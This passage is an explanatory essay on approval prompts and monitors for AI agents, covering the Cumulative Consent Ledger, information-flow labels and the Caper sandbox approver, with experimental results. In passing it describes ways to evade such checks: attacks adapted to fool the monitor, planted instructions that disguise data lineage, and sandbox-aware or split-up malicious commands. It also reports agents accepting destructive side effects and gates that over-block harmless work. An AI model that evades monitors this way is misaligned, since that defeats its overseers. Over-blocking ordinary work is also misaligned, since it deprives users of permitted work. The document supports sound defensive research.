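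Suppose a company dismisses an employee and asks an agent to remove that person's access to its systems. The agent proposes to delete the account, and the approval prompt shows a large blue button labeled "Keep the account". Keeping the account is reversible and destroys no data, but the former employee can still log in. Suspending the account would be better, since it blocks access and preserves the files. To recommend suspension, the software needs information about the purpose of the request as well as the risks of deletion.

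The browser experiments also never tested a safer alternative that would still let people complete their task. Turning back is equivalent to denying an agent's action, and Google made that existing choice more prominent without adding another way to reach the page. Its results suggest that people would often choose a prominent alternative, but they don't show whether the alternative would get their work done.

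Browser permissions are a closer parallel. Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, design guidance from the open-source project behind Chrome, suggests letting people grant part of what a site requests. For example, they could share an approximate location, allow access once, or choose a single font for a design site instead of revealing every font on their computer. The site can still work with less access. The guidance gives no figures on how well people choose among such options.

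It also argues that yes-or-no prompts work best when people can judge both how useful a request is and how someone might abuse it. Most people understand why a video call needs a camera and how a stranger could misuse one, but few would guess that a list of installed fonts can help a site identify their computer. Many shell commands are similarly hard for people to judge.

A consequence preview can do more about this than an SSL warning could. The browser can't detect whether an attack is under way, so Google's new text could only describe what attackers might be doing, in nearly the same words for every site. Software that has inspected an agent's proposed deletion can show how many files it would remove and who opened them last week. Felt and colleagues suggested making warnings specific to the user's situation but didn't test the idea. The 1.2-point gain from their new text is therefore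 a reason to doubt general warnings about danger, but a much weaker reason to doubt previews that give the facts of a particular action.

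## The Cumulative Consent Ledger: stating the consequence of many steps

Hossain and colleagues tested the Cumulative Consent Ledger, a preview they designed that gives the facts of one particular action, including facts from steps the agent took much earlier. It is meant for requests like the earlier one to email report.csv to an auditor, where the user has allowed only summary totals but the file contains raw invoice rows.

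Each step before that request can look ordinary too. An agent has to read the invoices to add them up, it often needs to write a file, and emailing the auditor is the task itself. The steps break the user's rule only in combination, which Hossain and colleagues call a cumulative authorization failure. A prompt that describes only the next step can't reveal this failure. A reviewer could find it in a complete log of the agent's work, but would have to pick out the entry where the agent copied the rows and connect it with a limit the user set much earlier.

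### Following data from file to file

The ledger relies on a monitor that records lineage as the agent works. When the agent asks to send report.csv, the monitor can trace the file back to the invoice rows, whatever name the agent has given it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method for this kind of tracking. Each piece of data carries a label, such as a list of the people who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a file made from both. Before the agent sends anything, the software checks that every recipient is on the list. The agent therefore can't send a file that carries the raw invoices' label to an auditor who isn't cleared to read those invoices.

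Language models make the tracking harder. Data is easy to trace when a program copies a column, but a model may read twenty documents and write one paragraph, and software can't reliably tell which of the twenty shaped it. Costa and colleagues therefore give the model's output the combined label of everything in its context. This is cautious, but applied strictly, it would also stop the agent from sending the summary totals, because the agent calculates them from the same invoices.

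A workable system needs exceptions. In the system Costa and colleagues built, an isolated model can answer a question about restricted data in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and a policy can release the answer because it contains so little information. The user's permission to send totals is a similar exception, but it still needs some care, because the total for a client with a single invoice is the amount on that invoice.

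Without exceptions, sensitive labels spread from step to step until they cover harmless work, which is known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in teams of agents whose tasks took 20 tool calls. When four of the calls brought in sensitive data, relaying every message through a central coordinator left about 5 percentage points more of the calls labeled sensitive than letting agents pass data directly to whichever agent needed it. Better layouts slowed the spread but couldn't prevent it. The simulation counted labels and ran no real tasks, so it doesn't show how much useful work a company would lose. But label creep would probably put a notice about confidential data on almost every approval request, and people would soon have good reason to ignore it.

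The monitor in the ledger compares the pending action and its lineage with the restriction that the user set for the task. It returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. It returns "unknown" when the records don't show whether the action breaks the restriction, for example because another program made the file and the monitor has no record of how. With only two verdicts, the monitor would have to classify such an action as either allowed or a violation.

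### From a log to a statement

Hossain and colleagues built the screen on four principles. It restates what the user intended, since the user may have set the limit long before the prompt appears. It ties the review to the exact action in the tool call. It combines the earlier steps into one statement of what the action would bring about. And it lets the reviewer check every claim against the underlying evidence, with any gaps in that evidence shown as gaps. For the auditor's file, a screen that followed these principles might read (the wording is invented):

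> Your limit: the auditor may receive summary totals only.
> Action: email report.csv to the auditor.
> Consequence: the auditor would receive raw invoice rows, which your limit excludes.
> Evidence: the agent copied the rows into report.csv at step 6. View the record.
> Approve / Deny

A chronological log could contain all of these facts, with the limit at the top, the copying somewhere in the middle and the email at the end. The ledger adds the connection between them, and Hossain and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether that connection is useful.

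### Eighty people and four screens

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and gave each one of four screens. Everyone judged 12 proposals, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions. Twenty people therefore used each screen, making 120 decisions about malicious proposals and 120 about harmless ones.

| Screen | Harmful proposals approved | Unsafe approval rate |
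|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with a short description | 66 of 120 | 55.0% |
| Fuller prompt that stopped short of the log | 52 of 120 | 43.3% |
| Chronological log | 39 of 120 | 32.5% |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 29 of 120 | 24.2% |

The ledger's unsafe approval rate was less than half that of the plain prompt, a gap of 30.8 points that is hard to attribute to chance, even with groups this small. But people also refused more harmless work with the ledger, as the legitimate approval rate fell from 91.7% with the plain prompt to 85.8%.

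Most of the improvement, 22.5 of the 30.8 points, came from replacing the plain prompt with the log, which shows the evidence without combining it into a consequence. For a designer whose product currently shows "Send file to auditor?", the first step is to show what is in the file and where it came from, in almost any order.

Only the comparison between the log and the ledger tests whether stating a consequence helps, because those two screens contained the same facts. The raw rate of unsafe approvals was 8.3 points lower with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues' adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, this interval implies about a 90% probability that the ledger is better. That is encouraging for a prototype but too weak to settle the question, particularly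 as the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

People who used the ledger also understood the situation better than those who used the log, and they decided faster. Their better understanding, with no increase in unsafe approvals, suggests that they were faster because the ledger saved them some of the work of piecing the history together, not because they clicked without reading. That would be a benefit even if the two screens were equally safe, because people are more likely to switch off a screen they find tiring.

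The ledger showed no advantage on violations that depended on several intermediate steps, even though it was designed to make such chains visible. People approved 7 of 30 such violations with the log and the same number with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed when data has passed through several files, and they suggest a small diagram of the data's lineage or a step-by-step derivation.

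They may be right, but the counts allow other explanations. Log users approved 23% of these violations and 36% of all the others, so the long chains weren't especially hard for people who had to reconstruct them unaided. With only 30 decisions on each side, the study could also easily have missed a true difference of 20 points in either direction. The result justifies testing long chains properly, but it gives little guidance on how to redesign the screen.

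### Better judgement or more suspicion

The ledger's lower unsafe approval rate could reflect better judgement or simply more refusals. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that check other models' work. The paper describes sensitivity (d′) as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the reviewer, and the criterion as where the reviewer draws the line between them.

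Hossain and colleagues don't report d′, but their pooled rates are enough to calculate it. The calculation converts each approval rate into a position on the standard bell curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1, and then subtracts the position of the unsafe rate from that of the legitimate rate:

- Plain prompt: 1.383 − 0.126, or about 1.26
- Ledger: 1.073 − (−0.701), or about 1.77

A reviewer who guessed would score 0. On these figures, people with the ledger were better at telling the two kinds of proposal apart and more inclined to refuse. If people with the plain prompt had kept their sensitivity of 1.26 but refused as many harmless proposals as the ledger group did, their unsafe approval rate would have fallen from 55% to about 43%. The ledger group's rate was 24%, so extra caution alone would account for about 12 points of the 31-point difference, and better discrimination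 would account for the other 19.

The estimate is rough. It pools people who may have had quite different thresholds for approving requests, and even if all the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the gain in d′ would run from just below 0 to just above 1. The calculation also compares the ledger only with the plain prompt. The ledger group approved slightly fewer harmless requests than the log group, so suspicion could account for part of the 8.3-point difference between the ledger and the log.

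### When harmful requests are rare

Half of the proposals in the experiment were malicious, a far higher share than most users of AI agents are likely to see. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe, as in the earlier example, and the experiment's rates stay the same, people with the plain prompt would stop 4.5 of the 10 and people with the ledger would stop 7.6. The ledger group would also refuse about 140 of the 990 harmless requests, compared with about 83 for the plain prompt group.

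So the ledger would stop about 3 more unsafe actions and refuse about 58 more harmless ones, or about 19 harmless refusals for each extra unsafe action stopped. Someone using an agent to send client records to outside parties might readily accept that, since a mistaken refusal wastes a few minutes and a leaked file can't be recalled. It wouldn't be worthwhile for an agent that tidies draft documents.

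However, the rates would probably change, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of visual search, such as looking for weapons in images of luggage. Making targets rare can by itself raise the share that people miss from 10% to between 30% and 40%. This happens mostly because people become more inclined to answer "nothing there", not because they see less well, and it usually reduces false alarms too.

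*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking the majority verdict of seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because voting amplifies an error that most people share. A company that responds to rare violations by asking more employees to sign off on each action could run into the same problem.

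This may not carry over to approval prompts. Several of the studies that Caruso and colleagues discuss found the effect only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, and someone who approves an email to an auditor may never find out that it contained the wrong rows. But the students in the blood-cell experiment got no feedback during the main task either. They had been told how common the cancerous cells were, and regular users of an agent form their own expectations about how often it does harm.

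If criterion shifts work the same way here, people using the ledger every day would refuse far fewer than 58 extra harmless requests, but they would also catch fewer unsafe ones. Suppose people became so trusting that they refused only 2% of harmless requests with either screen, while their sensitivity stayed at the values above. They would then approve about 79% of unsafe requests with the plain prompt and 61% with the ledger, so the ledger would still help, but most violations would get through. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, and want future studies to vary how common violations are.

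### How many decisions a firmer answer would take

The interval around the difference between log and ledger is wide largely because the study was small. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a standard formula for the number of observations needed to compare two proportions. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With the observed rates of 32.5% and 24.2%, the formula gives roughly 460 decisions about unsafe proposals for each screen, but the experiment had only 120 for each.

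Those 460 would have to be independent, but six decisions by the same person aren't, because a trusting person tends to approve several bad proposals and a suspicious one to refuse several. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* deals with the same problem among students taught in groups. The correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ measures how similar one person's decisions are. In education research, ρ is mostly between 0 and 0.2.

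| Similarity of one person's decisions (ρ) | Unsafe decisions needed per screen | People needed per screen, at six each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 460 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 690 | 115 |
| 0.2 | 920 | 153 |

Hossain and colleagues had 20 people per screen. Even the largest of these figures may be too small, because it is based on the observed difference, and the true difference could be smaller. If the ledger really lowered the unsafe approval rate from 32.5% to 27.5%, a study would need about 1,300 independent decisions per screen to detect the difference reliably.

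This doesn't mean the ledger failed. In *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, Gan (2025) points out that when a study finds no clear difference, the statistics alone can't show whether there is no effect or the sample was too small to reveal one. An online experiment could test this with a few hundred participants, which is an ordinary sample size.

### How often the monitor is right

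The volunteers judged the screens, which can only be as accurate as the monitor that supplies their facts. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately on 240 scripted moments when an agent was about to act. In half of them, the action would have been a violation.

| | Violation | Unknown | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 actual violations | 107 | 6 | 7 |
| 120 harmless actions | 5 | 2 | 113 |

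The monitor found 89.2% of the violations. It did better on violations recognisable from the action itself (38 of 40) than on those that could be recognised only by combining several steps (69 of 80). The cases were five variants of each of 24 templates, so they are less varied than the totals suggest.

The researchers also removed parts of the monitor to see which mattered. Without the lineage links, it found 48 of the 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. Without a running record of what the agent had done, it found only 16. Without the comparison with the user's restriction, it found 30, and its false alerts on 120 harmless cases rose from 5 to 15. This last result suggests that a preview should state the limit the user set, not just warn that an action involves sensitive data.

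The monitor can also work without a person, as a gate that blocks every action it classifies as a violation or unknown. The researchers tested two small language models on 120 malicious and 120 harmless runs each, once with the gate and once with every action approved.

| Agent | Gate | Malicious runs with an unsafe action carried out | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
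| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The gate prevented nearly nine in ten of the unsafe outcomes, but each agent completed four fewer tasks. The volunteers with the ledger refused 76% of harmful proposals and 14% of harmless ones. The gate and the volunteers judged different cases, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but like Anthropic's auto mode, they raise the question of why a person should be asked at all.

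One answer is that the monitor also has a base-rate problem. It raised false alerts on 4.2% of harmless actions. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe, it would catch about 9 of them and raise about 41 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in five would be real. Blocking every flagged action would annoy people, whereas a person who saw the stated consequence could approve most of the harmless ones.

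Missing records are another reason. When the researchers withheld part of the monitor's data, the monitor found 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. Blocking everything it marked unknown then reduced the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues propose letting the gate handle the clear cases and sending the unknown ones to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing. They didn't test this arrangement, which would give people the hardest decisions, where the experiment provides the least evidence.

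### A confident summary that is wrong

If the monitor misses a violation, the ledger could do harm that a log would not. Suppose the monitor loses track of the invoice rows when the agent converts the file to another format. The screen might then describe report.csv as a file of summary totals. A reviewer could still notice the copying in a log, but a clear and reassuring statement gives them less reason to look. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for a study of whether people notice deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries, which their own experiment did not test.

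The closest evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 employees of a large technology company reviewed a web-browsing agent's finished work and judged whether its answers were correct. One version showed them the agent's steps and screenshots. The other added a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, with links to the relevant steps. When the agent had wrongly reported that it met a requirement, the list repeated the mistake.

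People took 230 seconds on average to find errors with the list and 271 without it. Their judgements were right 77% of the time with the list and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 without it. That estimate is also imprecise, and reviewing a finished answer differs from approving an action. Still, it is worrying that a tidier presentation saved time but left people more confident in their mistakes.

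The ledger's safeguard is the link from each claim to its evidence. This helps only if people follow the link, and Chrome users rarely opened the optional explanations in SSL warnings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Reviewers will often not open a second screen to discover that the ledger is wrong. Showing the decisive evidence in the prompt itself, such as the first few rows of report.csv, would reduce the effort required.

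When the approver is a language model, a persuasive account may cause the opposite error, making the model reject correct recommendations. Chen and colleagues had five models review recommendations with accounts of how another model had reached them. Some accounts falsely described checking the requirement that the recommendation broke. The reviewing models still caught nearly every error, because they were always shown the contradicting evidence. But as the accounts grew more detailed, some models rejected more of the correct recommendations, and the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of them to 96%. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described reduced these false rejections.

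Attackers can also try to evade the monitor. When Hossain and colleagues tested it against attacks adapted to do this, it found 60 of the 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. Those attacks followed a fixed strategy, and an attacker who could keep adjusting to the monitor's responses might do better. A planted instruction would now have to make the request's lineage look innocent, not just the request itself. That is harder, but if it worked, the approval prompt would make the attack look safe.

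## Caper: running the command in a sandbox before deciding

The monitor behind the ledger works from records of what the agent has already done, which don't show what a shell command is about to do. Caper, a system that Wu and colleagues presented in October 2026, runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment that it can restore to its earlier state. An approver then sees what happened and decides whether to keep the result. The approver is a language model, so the experiments test which information leads to good decisions, not whether people would read it or act on it.

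### The same command in two projects

In the earlier example, `make clean && make` deletes replaceable build files in one project, and the source code and its history in the other. The Makefile, a file of build instructions, determines what gets deleted, so an approver that reads only the request and the command sees identical text in both cases.

Making the approver stricter doesn't help, because it can lower its unsafe approval rate only by also lowering its legitimate approval rate. If it allows this text 70% of the time, it allows the harmful and harmless versions equally often, so both rates are 70%. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that when two actions call for different decisions but look the same to the approver, no rule can guarantee the right answer to both.

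The approver also has to compare the command's effects with what the user asked for, because another user might want the source folder deleted.

### From snapshot to decision

Caper handles each shell command in six steps:

1. The agent proposes a command. It works in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and, in the experiments, no network access.
2. Caper takes a snapshot of the container.
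3. The command runs in the container. A tracing program logs its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The agent doesn't see the command's output yet.
4. Caper condenses the log into a short effects report.
5. The approver reads the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
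6. If the answer is "allow", Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. If it is "block", Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, with an instruction to choose a safer alternative instead of trying the same operation in another form.

In Caper, an allowed command runs only once, because the approver decides whether to keep changes it has already made in the container. This avoids a problem with ordinary dry runs, where files can change between the trial and the real run, just as they can while a saved call waits for approval.

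The log of a single command can run to tens of kilobytes, most of it routine loading of software. Caper's report keeps lasting changes to files, attempted connections, visible output, and reads of sensitive files such as those that hold passwords. It includes a diff for small text files. It also lists which files a process had read before it printed or sent something. This roughly indicates where the output may have come from, though reading a file and then connecting to a server doesn't prove that the file's contents went there. In one of the two benchmarks, the median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw log.

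In one recorded case, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which sounds like a routine check of a project's dependencies (the other software it needs). The report showed that the script had read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords and keys, and then tried to reach three network addresses. The approver blocked the command because it did more than check dependencies.

### Dangerous tasks and their safe twins

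Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. One of them, *SABER* (2026), gives agents coding tasks in which the obvious approach causes a specific harm, such as leaking a password or weakening a security control. The researchers used 682 of these tasks.

They built the other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects that Zhong and colleagues had created to test their file system. In each of the 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to do a job by running a particular tool, which does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. The harmful code sits in a readable script, behind a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program with no source code to read. Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request, command and surrounding files but a harmless tool, so blocking the tool in a safe twin is always a mistake.

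The agent in these runs was the language model GLM-5.3-Flash, and both Caper and Claude Code's auto mode used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to judge commands. The researchers also tested Caper inside Claude Code, in place of its built-in check.

| | No approval | Auto mode | Caper in Claude Code | Caper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABER: harm | 19.7% | 14.8% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| SABER: completed safely | 57.4% | 44.0% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
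| YoloFS-Ext: harm | 71.6% | 62.7% | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | 17.6% | 7.8% | 40.2% | 60.8% |
| YoloFS-Ext: safe twins blocked | – | 3.9% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, the same share as in the safe twins. It had blocked 89% in Anthropic's experiment, but there the danger was supposed to be clear from the command. In these tasks the danger was in code that came with the project. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive tool results, so it wouldn't have had access to that code even if the agent had opened the file.

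Blocking more commands wasn't enough to prevent harm. TS-Guard, a safety model from *ToolSafe* (2026), scores proposed actions by their text and history. On YoloFS-Ext, it blocked 39% of all commands but stopped the harmful one in only 9% of the dangerous tasks. Harm occurred in 94% of those tasks, more than with no approval.

Caper did less well on SABER. It cut harm by 13 percentage points, but the agent completed fewer tasks safely than it did with no approval. Caper blocked at least one command in 79% of the tasks, and SABER has no safe twins, so there is no simple way to tell how many of those blocks were mistakes. The researchers corrected SABER's scoring after finding false positives in their own runs. Under the original scoring, Caper's harm rate was 9.0%, still the lowest of the systems they compared.

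Even on YoloFS-Ext, the 1.0% includes only blocks of the command that runs the tool. Caper blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks. At most 102 of those 107 tasks were dangerous, so Caper blocked a command in at least five safe twins, although it blocked the tool itself in only one.

### Predicted and observed effects

The most informative experiment is an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Wu and colleagues kept the approver and its instructions the same and changed the evidence it received about the YoloFS-Ext commands. In one version, a model predicted each command's effects by reading the command and the files it referred to, without running anything.

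| Evidence given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 17.6% (18 of 102) | 61.8% (63 of 102) |
| Dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% (4) | 61.8% (63) |
| Dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% (8) | 1.0% (1) |
| Dialogue and observed effects, without the diff | 13.7% (14) | 2.9% (3) |

Predictions reduced harm at least as well as observation. The difference between four harmful outcomes and eight could easily be chance, since each system ran each task once. But predictions did not help the approver recognise harmless commands. The approver still blocked more than six in ten of them, as it had with no evidence about effects.

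One reason is that blocking a command and clearing it require different evidence. A single plausible danger is enough to justify a block, and a prediction can identify one. To clear a command, the approver has to be confident that nothing else will happen, and a prediction leaves room for doubt because it only states what a model expects. Observing a run can show that the tool created three files and changed nothing else that time, though it can't prove that the tool will always be harmless.

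Prediction failed on compiled programs because the predicting model couldn't read them, and the approver blocked all 24 of the harmless ones. But the approver also blocked 12 of the 26 harmless tools that were readable scripts. Wu and colleagues attribute the false blocks to the uncertainty that a prediction leaves. The approver may have distrusted accurate predictions only because they were predictions, or the predictions may have mentioned dangers that weren't there. Showing the approver the observed effects labelled as predictions would help to separate these explanations.

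Zhang, Xia and colleagues found a similar pattern with a program that reads project files by fixed rules. On 17 workflows, such as software builds and installations, it predicted on average 93% of the kinds of effect that later occurred, and 94% of its predictions were right. Yet the approval policy built on it required another approval in 17 of 18 cases. One likely reason is that the program's categories were broad, such as "changes files" or "uses the network". Almost every build changes files, so correctly predicting that a build will do so doesn't show that it is safe. A less demanding policy required another approval in only 7 cases but let through 2 of the 7 workflows whose effects went beyond what the command implied.

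Reading the code can also fail when someone rewrites it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested a gate that used their predictions to stop a build script from contacting a network address. They then rewrote the script in five ways, and the gate missed two of the new versions.

### What the approver needs to see

Removing the diff raised harmful outcomes from 8 to 14. All of the increase came from tools that overwrote a file, where harmful outcomes rose from 3 to 10. For tools that deleted a file, they fell from 5 to 4. A list of changes makes a deletion obvious but shows an overwritten file only as a change in size. In one task, the report listed `src/app.js` as shrinking from 29 bytes to 11, which could have been a routine edit. The diff showed that a comment reading "removed" had replaced the program's only line. A preview probably needs to show some of an overwritten file's content, not just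 its name.

More context sometimes made the approver's decisions worse. When the approver saw only the command and the observed effects, harm occurred in 1.0% of the dangerous tasks, and it blocked no safe twins. Adding the request and the full dialogue raised harm to 7.8%. Wu and colleagues don't explain the increase. Perhaps the user's instruction to run the tool made its side effects look authorised. The approver didn't need the request on YoloFS-Ext, because no user wanted the damage, but it does need it when the same deletion might be wanted in one task and harmful in another.

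The approver's ability mattered too. With a weaker model, observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The evidence helped this model identify harmless commands but not harmful ones. A person might respond to the same report like the stronger model or like the weaker one.

### A test where observation had no advantage

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, also compared predicted and observed effects, and found almost no difference in safety. Their agents carried out digital workflows under rules about which tools and data they could use. A gate checked each proposed action and sent blocked ones back for revision. One agent, the model Qwen3.5-27B, got these scores out of 100:

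| What the gate relied on | Following the safety rules | Completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Predicted effects | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Observed effects | 84.7 | 78.3 |
| Predictions with the risk reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |

The last row comes from a deliberately broken gate that treated risky actions as safe and safe ones as risky. It got the highest safety score, but the agent finished very little, as it would with an approver who denies everything.

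Zhao and colleagues' result is consistent with Caper's. In Caper's ablation, predictions and observations also prevented harm about equally well, and the advantage of observation was that it cleared more harmless commands. Zhao and colleagues couldn't measure that advantage because their tasks had no safe twins. Their tasks were also mainly about staying within permissions, whereas in YoloFS-Ext the harm is hidden in a tool's code, where observation can reveal the most.

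Their agents still broke rules after a sandbox had correctly checked individual actions. Checking one action doesn't cover what several steps do together, as with the auditor's file. Caper sends the approver the conversation history and the latest effects, but it keeps no record of lineage across steps like the one behind the ledger.

### Seeing the effects before or after they take hold

YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, holds an agent's changes for the user to review. It also shows the agent a summary of the changes after each command and lets the agent return to an earlier state. In the original test, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other 3, it saw the changes and accepted them. In one of them, a deployment script deleted the source folder, and the agent noted the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment.

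Wu and colleagues ran YoloFS inside Claude Code on their 102 dangerous tasks. The agent went back to an earlier state in 66 of them, and only 3 of those ended in harm. In the other 36 it never went back, and 33 ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 6.9% with Caper, also inside Claude Code. The agent completed 22.5% of the tasks safely with YoloFS and 40.2% with Caper.

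Wu and colleagues conclude that something other than the agent has to judge the changes before the system accepts them. Their comparison supports this combination but can't show whether the timing or the separate judge matters more, because YoloFS left the agent to judge its own work after the command, while Caper gave the evidence to a separate model before the agent could continue. Isolating the two factors would require testing a separate approver that reviews changes afterwards, or an agent that judges its own command before its effects are accepted.

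The comparison also left out the final human review that YoloFS depends on, because the researchers scored the files before the user could reject anything. The user might have caught some of the 35.3% during that review, though a user who trusted the agent could also have accepted the damage.

Timing matters most for effects that nobody can undo. A file system that can restore a deleted file still can't take back a password that has left the computer. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS without the prompts it normally shows before a program reads a sensitive file. Harm on SABER was 21.2%, slightly above the 19.7% with no approval, though a gap that small could be chance.

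*Flowsh* (2026) makes a person the approver. It runs a shell command in a temporary layer over the real files and checks the changes against a policy. If the policy blocks any change, the user accepts or rejects all the command's changes together, because keeping only some could leave the files inconsistent. A user who wants only part of the result has to reject everything and ask the agent for a narrower command.

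### The blocked database migration

In one case Wu and colleagues describe, a user asked the agent to run a database migration, an update to the database's structure, with the command `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables, and the data was lost.

With Caper, the agent ran the command in the sandbox, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. The approver blocked the command, citing data loss and the lack of a backup. Caper restored the database. The agent then read the migration script, copied the database to a backup file and ran the script without the other steps in `make migrate`. The migration succeeded and all the tables survived.

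The agent ended up using two of the safer alternatives described earlier, a backup first and a narrower action, and the user still got the migration. However, the drop in file size was an indirect clue. The database shrank because the command also compacted the file after deleting the tables. Many databases keep the empty space after a table is deleted, so the same loss could leave the file's size unchanged. A report naming the missing tables would have been more reliable, but Caper would have needed to understand the database's format to produce it.

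The case suggests that the reason for the block helped, since the agent's next steps addressed the missing backup. It doesn't show how much the instruction to choose a safer alternative contributed, and the agent might have found the safer route after a refusal that included neither. No test in the paper or its appendices removes the instruction while keeping the reason. The agent received the same kind of feedback in every ablation and in the runs with competing approvers outside Claude Code.

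Other researchers have compared explanations with bare refusals and found modest results. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls against formal rules, an explanation raised the share of denied actions that agents later completed properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. *MetaPermit* (2026), another access-control system, reports that detailed feedback helped agents finish the user's task after a denial. A generic "Tool call denied" message did not help, as agents recovered in 32.5% of cases with it and 34.9% with no message. Both studies support telling the agent what was wrong, but they don't isolate the effect of suggesting that it look for another route or test how a person would choose between routes.

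### The limits of a trial run

Caper can undo only what happens inside its container. An email, a payment or a change to a remote server would take effect before the approver decided, so the system has to block these during the trial. In the experiments, Caper cut off the network and recorded what each command tried to contact. This makes the trial safer but less realistic, because a program that needs to download something may fail before it reaches its harmful step. Wu and colleagues suggest using a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder answer, though a program might still behave differently when it receives the real one.

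*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that holds changes back, using database transactions, which let software inspect changes before they become permanent. In the paper's example, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and a hidden rule in the database also creates a notification that nobody approved. The system detects both changes and cancels them. It can't cancel a payment request already sent to an outside service. If the reply gets lost, the agent may have no way to confirm that the payment went through, and trying again could pay the bill twice.

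Tracing has gaps even on one machine. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) also runs commands in a temporary layer, but uses fixed formal rules to judge them. It can't follow in detail what happens inside background services or database queries, so it blocks such actions when they cross that boundary.

A trial is also only one run, and a tool may act differently on another day, with other data or on another machine. Malicious software can check whether it is in a sandbox and do nothing harmful until it runs outside one, or make a change that causes damage during a later build. An attacker could also split the harm across several commands that each look harmless, or put text in a file to mislead the approver when it appears in the report. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to Caper, so the harm rates of 6.7% and 7.8% are weak evidence of how well it would work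 against one.

Caper took little time and money in the experiments. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, about the same as without the effects report, and the sandbox added about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. At about ten approvals per task, the total wait is well over half a minute. Model use cost about 1.9 cents per task with Caper, compared with 0.6 cents with no approval. But half of the benchmark commands finished in under a tenth of a second, and slower commands would mean longer waits. If a build takes 20 minutes, the approver has to wait 20 minutes to see its effects, and blocking the build discards that work. A large shared drive could also take much longer to copy or scan than a small project.

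The trial can cause harm if the isolation fails. For example, an unknown script being tested for password theft could steal passwords during the test. Caper holds back the command's output, and its report gives the type but not the value of any password or key it detects there, but these measures don't stop a script with internet access from sending passwords out. A developer who uses trial runs to produce previews therefore has to block outside connections first and keep the command away from live systems, including any it could reach through a shared folder or a saved login.

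## Rules about spending, sending, deleting and private data: a study of 113 people

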